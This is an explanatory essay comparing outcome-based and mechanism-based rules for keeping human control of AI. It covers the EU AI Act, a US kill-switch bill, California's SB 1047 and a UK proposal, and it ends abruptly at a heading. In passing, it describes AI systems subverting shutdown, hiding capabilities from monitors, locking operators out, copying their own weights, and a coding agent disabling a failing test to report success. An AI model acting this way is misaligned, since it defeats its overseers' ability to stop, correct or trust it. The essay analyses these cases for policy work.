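# Requiring Human Control of AI by Outcome or by Mechanism

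## Two ways to write a rule that keeps people in control

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) means, roughly, that people still decide what an AI system does and can stop it or repair the damage when it goes wrong. AI agents make this harder than earlier software did because they carry out whole tasks by themselves, sending messages, changing files and spending money, often faster than anyone can follow. Lawmakers and regulators can write rules to preserve human control in two ways. An outcome requirement states the result and leaves the means to the firm, as in "a person must be able to stop the system within one minute". A mechanism requirement names the technical or procedural control the firm must install, as in "the system must have a stop button".

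Safety regulators faced this choice long before AI. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2019), sorts their rules on a grid. One dimension is whether a rule requires a means (an action or a device) or an end (a result). The other is whether the rule is narrow ("micro"), addressing one link in the chain of causes that leads to harm, or broad ("macro"), addressing the harm itself. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 American study, uses the same grid and gives these examples.

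| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow target | Mechanism requirement: install a particular type of valve | Narrow outcome requirement: show that everyone can leave a building in a designated time |
| Broad target | Management requirement: set up and run a safety management programme | Broad outcome requirement: keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

A management requirement obliges a firm to plan for a risk, follow its plan and document it. Regulators often call such rules "performance-based", as they do outcome requirements. The National Academies consider the label confusing, since a management requirement lets the firm choose the devices but tells its managers what to do. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, want most AI regulation to consist of management requirements. They group narrow outcome requirements with mechanism requirements as "guardrails",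 and contrast both with a "leash", a duty of continuous, managed vigilance. But a management requirement does not ensure that people can control an AI. A firm can analyse, plan and document how its staff would stop an agent, and still find that they cannot when they need to.

### What people need to be able to do

Control consists of several abilities, and in practice a person can have some of them without the others. Suppose a company has an AI agent that pays 2,000 supplier invoices a day. Refusal means that a person declines the agent's output or stops its action, and the decision takes effect. For example, if a clerk rejects a payment, the money stays in the company's account. Review means that a person examines an output or action with enough time, information and skill to judge it. Correction means that a person changes a decision, or the system's later behaviour, and the change holds.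 Rollback means returning the system, or what it has changed in the world, to an earlier acceptable state.

The company can have any one of these without the others. A clerk who can reject a payment but can't see the purchase order has refusal without review. An auditor who reads last month's payments has review, but can't refuse any of them. If someone corrects a supplier's account number in the agent's records, tomorrow's payment will go to the right place, but without rollback, yesterday's money is still missing. If the bank returns a wrong payment and the agent makes it again the next morning, the company has rollback but not correction.

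Rollback needs the most care because the word covers two different operations. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, separates an agent's epistemic state (its context, beliefs and accumulated information) from the world state (the changes its actions have made outside it). A firm can restore the agent's own state from a saved copy, but whether it can restore the world depends on what the agent did. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which proposes a vocabulary for classifying agents' actions by reversibility, does not count a restored local file as proof that a disclosure has been undone, because someone may already have read the disclosed information.

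Payments and sent messages often have "no literal undo", according to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), because they now sit in systems that the agent does not own. Of the 435 works that the survey coded, 27 exposed any rollback mechanism. Usually the only option is compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund. Restoring the agent can make things worse, even when the restore is technically clean. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents built on large language models, describes how a restored agent may write a slightly different version of a request that it has already sent, which the receiving server then treats as new. An invoice agent that did this would pay twice. The same study counts permission and reversibility as independent guarantees. A manager's approval of an invoice payment, for example, does not make the money easier to get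 back.

### Watching and being able to act

Authors use "oversight" and "control" inconsistently. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) draw on the management literature to define control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight as monitoring what others do without doing it directly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines human oversight more broadly, as any deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of an AI system sufficiently for a specific task, which would include much of what the first paper calls control. In the narrower usage, oversight means watching and judging, and control means being able to change what happens. That usage is better for comparing rules, because a firm can easily provide one without the other.

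The overseer, the person a firm assigns to watch an AI system and intervene, needs to be capable of both control and review. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work: causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise a risk), self-control (for instance, not being exhausted or drunk) and fitting intentions (the motivation to do the job properly). Causal power is the same as control, and review depends on epistemic access. The clerk with the reject button has only causal power, and so can control the system but not review it.

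This is why the popular phrase "human in the loop", meaning that the system cannot act until a person has played a part, reveals little about whether people are in control. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person can be necessary to every decision and still provide no meaningful oversight, while someone outside the decision chain who can actually monitor the system and step in may provide more. Manheim and Homewood likewise hold that a firm which reports a human in the loop has not yet shown meaningful supervision, and must still argue that the arrangement addresses the particular risk.

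### Stating an outcome precisely

"People must be able to stop the system" is an outcome requirement, but nobody could say whether a given firm meets it. A precise version has this form:

> Under stated conditions C, when an authorised person gives a command, the system reaches the commanded state within time T with probability at least p.

In symbols, P(commanded state within T | command, C) ≥ p. Ordinary service contracts between software companies already contain promises of this shape. *Model Checking Probabilistic Real-Time Properties for Service-Oriented Systems with Service Level Agreements* (2011) gives as typical "with at least 95% a request is answered within 20ms". A shutdown capability, the demonstrated ability to stop a system within a stated time, is the same promise with "stopped" as the commanded state. (Politicians tend to say "kill switch", which sounds like a mechanism.)

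The rule's meaning depends mostly on T, p and C, so leaving them vague leaves the rule vague. Whether the time limit T is strict or lax depends on the speed of the system. If the invoice agent spreads its 2,000 payments evenly over eight hours, it makes about four a minute, so about four more payments go out during a stop that takes one minute, and 250 during a stop that takes an hour. If the agent instead releases ten payments a second, 600 go out during a one-minute stop, and all 2,000 go out in 200 seconds. Some systems act too fast for people to control; Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection. In the form above, the clock starts at the command, so if nobody notices an error for three weeks, that delay does not count against the firm. A drafter who wants errors to be noticed has to require review as well.

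Small differences in p matter when a company gives many commands. If a company orders ten payments reversed each day, a rule with p = 0.99 allows one failure every ten days on average. With p = 0.9999, it allows one every 1,000 days, or nearly three years. An average can also hide which commands fail. If the one failure in a hundred is always the largest payment, the company loses that money but still meets the rule, unless the rule sets a separate p for large payments.

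The conditions under which a promise of control must hold matter most and get the least attention. A firm that promises a reliable stop "in normal operation" has promised very little, since people mostly want to stop a system when it is not operating normally. The promise should state whether it covers nights, a network failure, a day with three times the usual volume, and an agent that works around the control. The calculation of the combined system's behaviour in the 2011 paper on service contracts allows for uncertain behaviour by both the customers and the server. A rule on human control needs similar breadth, because the people giving the commands can fail too. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) repeats an older formula in which a performance standard has three parts: a requirement in words, a criterion in numbers and a test. T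 and p supply the criterion, and the conditions under which someone runs the test determine how demanding it is.

### The invoice agent under both rules

The rule for the invoice agent might require an outcome, which is that the company can refuse any payment before release or recover it within a day. It might instead require a set of mechanisms: a 30-minute hold on every payment, a person's approval, a log and a stop button.

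A company could follow the mechanism rule fully with only one reviewer. Working eight hours without breaks, that reviewer would have 14.4 seconds per payment to open the invoice, find the purchase order, compare the bank details and decide. If a proper check takes three minutes, one person can do 160 a day, or 8% of the total, and checking every payment would take between twelve and thirteen full-time reviewers. The hold doesn't give the reviewer more time for each payment. At a steady pace, it keeps about 125 payments waiting at any moment, and extending it to a full day would only lengthen the queue.

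Now a forged invoice arrives with a real supplier's name and a criminal's account number. The payment waits its 30 minutes, the reviewer approves it along with 249 others that hour, and the log records the reviewer's name and the time. In the afternoon, the real supplier calls. Someone presses the stop button, which prevents further payments but doesn't reverse this one, and the recipient has already emptied the account. An inspector checking for the four mechanisms would find them all present and working.

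The company could reasonably reply that it followed the outcome rule. The rule says it must be able to refuse any payment, and the reviewer could have pressed "reject" on any of the 2,000. Read loosely, the rule permits this. A stricter condition would fix the problem by counting a chance to refuse only if a trained reviewer had the purchase order and at least three minutes. Under that condition the company clearly fails, because it has a real chance to refuse only a small share of its payments and cannot reverse any of them.

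A second company has no 30-minute hold, no approval step, no agent log beyond its ordinary bank statements and no stop button. Its agent cannot pay anyone directly. It writes each payment into an outbox, where a separate program compares it with the purchase order and the supplier's confirmed account details, and releases it within seconds if they match. An intermediary then holds the money for 24 hours before passing it to the supplier, and returns it at once if the company asks during that time. Researchers have built the main parts of such a design. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes Cordon, which stages an agent's outward actions in an outbox and checks them together before release, and Planarian, which records a compensating action for each remote change and replays it on rollback. Planarian works only if the compensating actions exist and succeed, and the second company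 similarly depends on its intermediary to return the money when asked. As long as the intermediary does so, the company can recover any payment within a day, so it meets the outcome rule even though it breaches the mechanism rule on all four counts.

The second company's rule also protects it for only one day, the limit its writer chose. If a forgery gets past the matching program and is discovered on the third day, the second company loses as much as the first.

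### Seeing in the dark and having lights

The two forms are usually harder to tell apart than in the invoice example. In *Wood v. General Motors Corp* (1988), the First Circuit, an American appeals court, had to decide whether Patricia Wood, paralysed in a car crash, could sue the manufacturer under state law for fitting seat belts but no air bags. She argued that such a lawsuit sets a design standard and so could never conflict with the federal safety standards, which by statute concern performance. The judges, who ruled against her, accepted the distinction in principle but wrote that "in practice the line is not so clear". They observed that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring a car to have lights. The federal standard on crash protection itself mixed the two, since it aimed to protect passengers but specified seat belts or air-bag-like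 devices as the ways to do it.

Montgomery and colleagues find the remark about lights somewhat unimaginative, because an infrared system might one day let a driver see in the dark more cheaply. That objection is fair, but it concerns the future, while Coglianese's point is about the present. If there is currently only one way to reach a required end, a rule that commands the end gives a firm no more freedom than a rule that commands the means.

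The two forms are the ends of a scale, and a drafter can move a rule along it by changing its details. "Handle the company's money safely" is at the far outcome end, close to the "Be safe" that one of Montgomery and colleagues used to hear at the Federal Aviation Administration as the purest performance standard. "Refuse any payment, or recover it within a day" is more definite but still allows the outbox and the intermediary. "Keep every payment stoppable for 30 minutes after the agent proposes it" is worded as an outcome, but in practice it requires the 30-minute hold. A mechanism rule can also move toward the outcome end. The National Academies mention rules that require protective equipment, which is a means, and also require that the equipment pass tests for fire and impact resistance, which are ends. "A person must approve each payment, with the purchase order and at least three minutes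 to look at it" is similarly mixed. The company with one reviewer would break this rule, and the company with the outbox would still be in breach.

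## What current laws and bills require

Lawmakers in Europe, the United States and Britain have all tried to put human control of AI into words, and most of their texts fall between the two ends of the scale. Only the European Union's AI Act is law, and its duties on human oversight do not start until December 2027. The US Congress has a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. California has a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 and a set of recommendations that Newsom published in November 2026. The British government has proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact. (EU data protection law, which restricts decisions made wholly by machine, is older and has its own court cases.)

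### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, which can seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a page from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, gives AI in critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement as examples. The Act does not list paying suppliers as a high-risk use, so the invoice agent would most likely escape these duties, but a tool that ranks job applicants would have to meet them. Suppose an employer buys such a tool, receives 2,000 applications for a post, and assigns one recruiter to oversee the ranking.

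Article 14 mainly addresses the developer, which the Act calls the "provider". Article 26 covers the deployer, in this case the employer. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya gives the full text of Article 14 on its page *Article 14 Human Oversight*, and another law firm, Osborne Clarke (2026), reproduces Article 26 with the July 2026 amendments marked. The main oversight clauses in the two articles are grouped below.

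| Clause | Duty | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | Design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use | Outcome |
| 14(3) | Choose oversight measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and its context | Management |
| 14(4)(a)–(c) | Enable overseers to understand and monitor the system, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias | Outcome |
| 14(4)(d) | Enable overseers to decide against using the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output | Outcome |
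| 14(4)(e) | Enable overseers to intervene, or to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure | Mixed |
| 14(5) | Have two competent people separately confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it | Mechanism |
| 26(1) | Use the system according to the developer's instructions | Management |
| 26(2) | Assign overseers who have competence, training, authority and support | Mechanism, with conditions on the person |
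| 26(5) | Monitor the system, and suspend its use and report if it presents a risk | Management |
| 26(6) | Keep the system's logs for at least six months | Mechanism |

(Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is evidence against it.)

Most of Article 14 therefore consists of outcomes, but these concern what an overseer is able to do. The developer must supply a tool whose ranking the recruiter can understand and set aside, whether or not the recruiter ever does so.

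A precise outcome requirement needs a time limit T, a probability p and conditions C, and the article specifies only part of C. Oversight must aim to reduce risks both in the system's intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers more than "in normal operation". The article sets no time limit for a halt and no required reliability, and the abilities in paragraph 4 apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". The words "in a safe state" add a protection that a stop button alone lacks, because cutting off a system that controls a pump or a train could cause the harm that the overseer wanted to prevent.

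An overseer who "reverses" the tool's output under paragraph 4 may not be able to undo its effects. The recruiter can move an applicant from the bottom of the list to the top, but this does not help the applicant if the employer has already sent the rejection letters and hired someone else. The article also does not require the tool to stop making the same mistake in the next round of hiring. Article 20 of the Act requires a developer to correct a system that it has reason to think breaks the Act, by repairing, withdrawing, disabling or recalling it, but an overseer's judgement that a decision was wrong would not be enough by itself to trigger this duty.

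Article 14 also does not address AI systems that work around their controls. Recital 73, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, calls for oversight measures that guarantee, where appropriate, built-in constraints the system itself cannot override. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding, and Article 14 does not repeat the point. This omission hardly matters for a tool that ranks applicants, but it matters more for agents, which can change an outside system before anyone reviews the result. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of eight jurisdictions, notes that existing policies often fail to directly address authority, monitoring and intervention for agents.

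The requirement for two people in paragraph 5 is the only pure mechanism in the article. It can guarantee that two people confirm a match, but not that they judge it independently. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, together they would let through 1% (0.1 × 0.1), but if the second person always goes along with the first, the figure stays at 10%. Recital 73 suggests that it could be enough for the system to log both confirmations automatically, and the logs would look the same in both cases. The requirement also does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum wherever EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a wrong match in these areas can lead to detention.

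Article 26 then requires a person to be assigned as overseer. The competence and authority it requires correspond fairly well to the knowledge and the means to intervene that researchers list among the conditions for an effective overseer, but it doesn't mention time. A recruiter with a 40-hour week and 2,000 applications has 72 seconds for each. The developer can reply that its tool is easy to oversee for anyone who has ten minutes per applicant, and the employer can reply that its recruiter has the training and authority to overturn any ranking. A regulator could, and probably should, argue that the "support" in Article 26 includes enough time, but neither article specifies how much is enough.

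### How standards turn the outcome into mechanisms

The phrase "effectively overseen" gives engineers little guidance, and the Act leaves the detail to technical standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks CEN and CENELEC to draft a standard for a particular requirement. A joint committee of experts from industry, society and academia writes it, with Commission officials as observers. National standards bodies comment and vote on it. The Commission then checks whether the finished text meets the Act's requirements. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, making it a "harmonised standard".

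From then on, a system that complies with the standard has a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to show that the system breaks the law. Under Article 40, which the Commission cites in its formal request to the standards bodies, the presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers.

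Suppose, as an invented example, that the standard tells developers of hiring tools to display the three factors that most affected each ranking and to put an "overturn" button beside it. The law would presume that a developer that builds both has enabled recruiters to interpret and override the output. If a regulator then finds that recruiters overturn almost nothing, even when the ranking is plainly wrong, the regulator has to prove that the design is at fault. Another developer could ignore the standard and run trials to show that recruiters catch the tool's mistakes by some other means, but it would carry the burden of proof itself. Most firms will presumably follow the standard because that is easier. This arrangement is close to a safe harbour, a named way of complying that the law accepts as sufficient but does not require. The difference is that the authorities can still rebut the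 presumption.

The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including human oversight. The first to take effect as a harmonised standard was EN 18286, on quality management, on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The Act's quality management requirement is therefore the first to gain a presumption of conformity. The standard deals with how a firm organises itself to comply, so a firm could follow it and still sell a tool that nobody can oversee.

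The human oversight standard was still a draft in the autumn of 2026. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British counterpart, gives its scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight, and is not specific to any sector. That breadth limits how exact the standard can be, because it has to cover both a hiring tool, which could safely take an hour to stop, and a system that helps to run a power grid, which could not. A single time limit would be too lax for the grid or needlessly strict for the hiring tool. The drafters may well tell each developer to set and record its own limits, which would turn much of Article 14 into a management requirement instead of a set of mechanisms.

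CEN and CENELEC have also decided to speed up their work on standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they can skip the final vote on a standard if the public enquiry goes well, and deal with the comments in the next version. They call the measure exceptional and temporary. If they use it for human oversight, an expert who pointed out in September 2026 that a control does not work would have to wait until the second edition for a fix, while developers could already claim the presumption of conformity under the first.

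The delay in writing standards has also delayed the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. According to its second recital, compliance was more burdensome than expected because standards were late, as were national arrangements for governance and for assessing systems. Data Protection Report (2026), a law blog, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems such as the hiring tool and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms the month of each new date and gives the original date as 2 August 2026, so the hiring tool's developer gained 16 months.

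The postponement partly supports the view that an outcome requirement is unworkable until someone specifies the mechanisms, since the EU declined to apply "effectively overseen" on its own. But the missing national authorities would have been a problem for any kind of rule, because even a rule requiring a specific mechanism, such as a stop button, needs someone to inspect for it.

The Omnibus also weakened an outcome requirement. Article 4 of the Act had obliged developers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding, which an employer could do by offering a course. According to Recital 8, a strict duty to reach a sufficient level did not suit every kind of firm and burdened small ones. Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to be competent.

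Another part of the same regulation sets a much tighter outcome requirement. The Omnibus bans AI systems that foreseeably generate intimate images of people without their consent, unless the developer has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under Recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" such output. The recital lists data cleaning, refusal training and filters as examples but requires none of them. Article 14 has no equivalent of "demonstrably". It would be stronger if developers had to demonstrate that overseers using their system notice its errors and can act on them.

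### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu's bill, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dates from July 2026 and has not become law. Despite the title, it does not prescribe a switch. A covered firm would have to "maintain a technical capability" to do four things:

- stop inference, which means stopping the model from running and producing output;
- terminate users' access;
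- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

These are outcomes, because the firm can choose how to achieve them. The bill leaves T, p and C blank and does not define "shut down". Once inference has stopped, the model produces nothing, so it is unclear what a shutdown would add. It might mean halting further training, but the bill does not mention training. It can't mean deletion, because a firm under a shutdown order must preserve the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would have 90 days after enactment to turn the four capabilities into a binding rule, and could fill in some of these blanks.

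The bill applies only to very large businesses. The computing power used to develop the system must have cost more than $100 million at market prices, and the firm must offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. These definitions would exclude a developer that keeps its most capable model for its own staff, or one that has just released a model and not yet earned enough from it. The secretary must update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, which could close both gaps.

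While writing the rule, the secretary must consider a graduated set of measures for use when there is a credible risk of an incident. The firm might slow the system, restrict users' access or computing power, disable one capability, suspend the system or shut it down. It might also move an operation that depends on the system to a backup or to "an earlier version". This last measure is the closest to a rollback requirement in the texts discussed here, but the secretary only has to consider it, and it would restore only the system. For example, the invoice agent could be returned to last month's version within minutes, but that would not recover the money from the criminal.

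The secretary must also publish voluntary standards for shutting down a system within 180 days of enactment. Since the binding rule is due after 90 days, firms could spend three months under the rule before they see the standards. Unlike in the EU, following the standards would not create a presumption of conformity, but a firm could cite its good-faith efforts, which the secretary must consider when setting a penalty.

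The power to order a shutdown depends on a "covered incident", which must have happened outside structured testing. The definition has four branches:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
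- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions, subverting a shutdown mechanism or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

A firm must report any such incident within 15 days of learning of it. After consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, the secretary determines whether an incident has occurred. If the secretary finds that one has, the secretary may order the firm to take proportionate action, including any of the four listed above. The firm must then preserve the weights and the system's records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable". It has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary does not answer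 within five days, the request is treated as refused. The firm can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

### When anyone checks that the shutdown works

After the firm confirms that it has obeyed the order, the secretary must verify this through an audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. This is the bill's only compulsory check on the firm's ability to shut down its system. The bill does not require a firm to stop its system in a drill, or to show that it could, before an emergency, so a firm could comply with the bill's text for years without knowing whether its shutdown works until it receives an order. The secretary could use the bill's subpoena and investigation powers to ask for test records, if the firm has any, and could perhaps write drills into the rule.

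The penalties look severe enough to make firms careful. The secretary could fine a firm up to $2 million a day for breaking the section, and up to $20 million a day for breaking the part on emergency orders. Even the lower maximum exceeds the roughly $1.4 million a day that a firm at the $500 million revenue threshold earns from the system, and the higher one would add up to a year of that revenue in 25 days. For a firm that earns $50 billion a year, $20 million is about 15% of a day's revenue.

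However, the bill also excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the firm corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A shutdown mechanism that fails when used is arguably such a defect. On that reading, a firm that took 29 days to stop a dangerous system could avoid up to $580 million in fines. The 30 days begin only when the firm discovers the defect, so a firm can delay the deadline by not testing its shutdown mechanism. A court might read the clause more narrowly, but requiring shutdown drills would remove the problem because firms would discover most defects before an emergency.

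In ordinary conditions, firms that sell access to AI models can probably do most of what the bill requires, since they need to be able to suspend customers who don't pay. Their ability to comply is less certain in abnormal conditions. An opinion piece against the bill, the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), opens with a scenario in which an AI has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. An order to the firm would then be useless, because the people receiving it would be locked out. This scenario is a stronger argument for defining C broadly enough to include a system that resists, and for testing under those conditions, than it is against a shutdown duty.

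### California's vetoed bill and its 2026 recommendations

In 2024, California's legislature had already passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which would have required developers of the largest models to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". Unlike the federal bill, it defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of the model, the operation of the model itself, and the operation of all derivatives (copies and modified versions) that the developer controls.

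That definition is broader than the federal one. It includes training, and the duty began before the developer started to train the model, so it would have covered a system that no customer had ever used. But the word "controls" limits it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run a copy on their own machines, and SB 1047 did not require the developer to stop those copies, which it has no way to reach.

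SB 1047 set T only as "promptly," which is nearly as vague as the federal bill, where T has no value at all. SB 1047 also added management requirements. The developer had to write a safety protocol that described in detail the conditions under which it would order a full shutdown, put senior staff in charge of following the protocol, and review it every year. The protocol had to be specific enough for a third party to tell readily whether the developer had followed it. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, including with the shutdown duty.

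SB 1047 would have required a check before an emergency, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act places the check afterwards. SB 1047's shutdown clause does not mention testing, so the yearly audit might not have included a test, and an auditor might have accepted a well-written procedure and a list of people to call. But an auditor who has to sign a report is likely to ask when the developer last tried the procedure.

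Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. On 18 November 2026 his office published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which addresses the same subject. Its recommendations include verified risk-containment protocols for shutting down models and a power for the state to issue an emergency shutdown order, according to the governor's official summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). LAist reported the proposal as an "AI kill switch" in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The legislature would have to turn these proposals into law.

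The 2026 proposal adds the word "verified" and applies it to the shutdown protocol itself, whereas SB 1047 would have had an auditor check compliance in general. The value of this change will depend on what the legislature requires the verifier to check. An inspector could confirm that a protocol exists and is complete, which would be a management requirement. Or the inspector could give the shutdown command at an agreed time, watch the model stop and record how long it took, which would establish a shutdown capability in the full sense. It is also unsettled who the verifiers would be, though California and other states have been considering independent verification bodies.

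The proposed emergency order would have a state official, rather than the developer, decide on a shutdown. Under SB 1047, the developer would have set the conditions for a shutdown in its own protocol, and a developer about to lose much of its income might well interpret them in its own favor. A state official has no such incentive but knows much less about the system.

### The Manchester Compact

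The British proposal contains no mechanisms. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement built around four "guardrails". Britain will pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) states the guardrail on control as a requirement that AI should do what people want and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". The other three are that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that the public can be confident AI is a force for good.

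In the sentence on control, "we can tell when it is going wrong" describes a kind of review that includes noticing an error, which a time limit on shutdown does not cover. "Step in" includes refusal and could include correction, but the sentence does not mention repairing the damage. It also does not make clear who "we" are. An employer's recruiter, a developer's engineers and a government could each claim the role, and an arrangement that lets one of them step in may leave the other two able only to watch.

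Nobody could enforce the sentence as it stands, but a diplomatic text does not need to be enforceable as a statute does. Governments that disagree about stop buttons and approval steps can all sign it. The detail is supposed to follow in new international standards, which Britain's AI Security Institute will publish for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Like the EU, Britain has set the outcome first and left the specifications for later, and it risks the same wait for them.

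In September 2026 the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch, Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The line quoted in that headline goes on to say that the systems would be "created in the US", which points to a weakness of any national shutdown rule, since it gives a country no control over systems that run elsewhere. An international outcome requirement would at least address that problem, if enough countries adopted and enforced it.

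### Who may order a shutdown, and what it stops

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article on the legal website Lawfare, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers want kill switches but leave it dangerously unclear who activates them, what they shut off and when using them is justified.

The deployer's overseer decides under the AI Act, the secretary of homeland security under the federal bill, the developer under SB 1047 and the state under California's new proposal. These powers could conflict if several of the texts applied together. If Congress and California both acted, a developer in San Francisco could receive a federal order to slow a model down and a state order to switch it off. American officials have also found a way to act without a new law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most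 advanced models, which returned on 1 July. As Lawfare explains, the department can send a company a letter that imposes a licence requirement at once, without the usual public consultation. In effect, the department can order a shutdown without the definitions, deadlines and appeals in Lieu's bill.

The effect of a shutdown depends on where in the system it is applied. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from a Georgetown University research centre, describes possible shutdowns at each layer of the technology that AI runs on. Suspending one account stops one customer's agent, while stopping all inference on a popular model cuts off every hospital, bank and school that relies on it. This is why both the federal bill and SB 1047 require the decision-maker to consider disruption to critical infrastructure. If an AI has already copied its weights to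 someone else's computers, the developer can perform all four of the federal bill's required actions on its own servers without affecting the copy.

Cutting the electricity is the usual last resort in such discussions. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this both quickly and lawfully. Officials might also struggle to find the machines. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. Klaassen and Frazier find that even the question of who decides is unsettled, but the criticism about implementation applies more strongly to the federal bill, which names the responsible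 official and specifies the appeal procedure to the hour but never requires anyone to use the shutdown mechanism.

The federal definition permits a shutdown only at a late stage, but on broad grounds. The secretary can order one only after an incident "has occurred", while a credible risk of an incident triggers only graduated measures, which the secretary may or may not adopt. Yet pursuing any goal that the developer or operator did not intend can count as loss of control. A coding agent that disables a failing test to report success has arguably done that, and nobody would want to close down a national service because of it. The main protection against such overreach is the requirement that an order be proportionate, which leaves a great deal to one official's judgement.

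### The four abilities in each text

All the texts provide for some way of stopping an AI, but they cover the other abilities less consistently. In the table, "optional" marks a measure the secretary must consider but need not require.

| Text | Refusal | Review | Correction | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (law; applies from December 2027) | Outcome: disregard or override an output. Mixed: stop button or similar procedure | Outcome: understand, monitor and interpret. Mechanism: two people confirm biometric matches | Outcome, for a single output only: "reverse" it | None |
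| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill, 2026) | Outcome: stop the model, cut off users, shut down | None for individual outputs. Management: report incidents within 15 days | Optional: disable or restrict a capability | Optional: return to an earlier version of the system, with no duty to repair its effects |
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Outcome: prompt full shutdown. Management: protocol stating when | None for individual outputs. Management: yearly audit of the developer | None in the shutdown clause | None in the shutdown clause |
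| California's shutdown proposals (2026) | Management: verified shutdown protocols, which become an outcome requirement if verifiers test the shutdown itself. State power to order a shutdown | Outside the shutdown proposals | Outside the shutdown proposals | Outside the shutdown proposals |
| Manchester Compact (UK proposal, 2026) | Outcome: "step in" | Outcome: "tell when it is going wrong" | Outcome, if "step in" extends that far | None |

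## What regulatory theory predicts

Most of the laws and bills above state an outcome without specifying a time limit or how reliably it must be achieved. Economists and legal scholars have argued for decades about when that is wise, usually with factories, cars and chemicals in mind. They give good reasons to expect outcome and mechanism requirements each to work in some conditions and fail in others, but their arguments rest more on reasoning than on measurement. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, an essay by Coglianese, describes the supposed superiority of outcome requirements as "largely theoretical, even conjectural". Decker (2018), in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a study for the British government, likewise found little systematic research on how the two forms work in practice.

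### Letting firms choose the means

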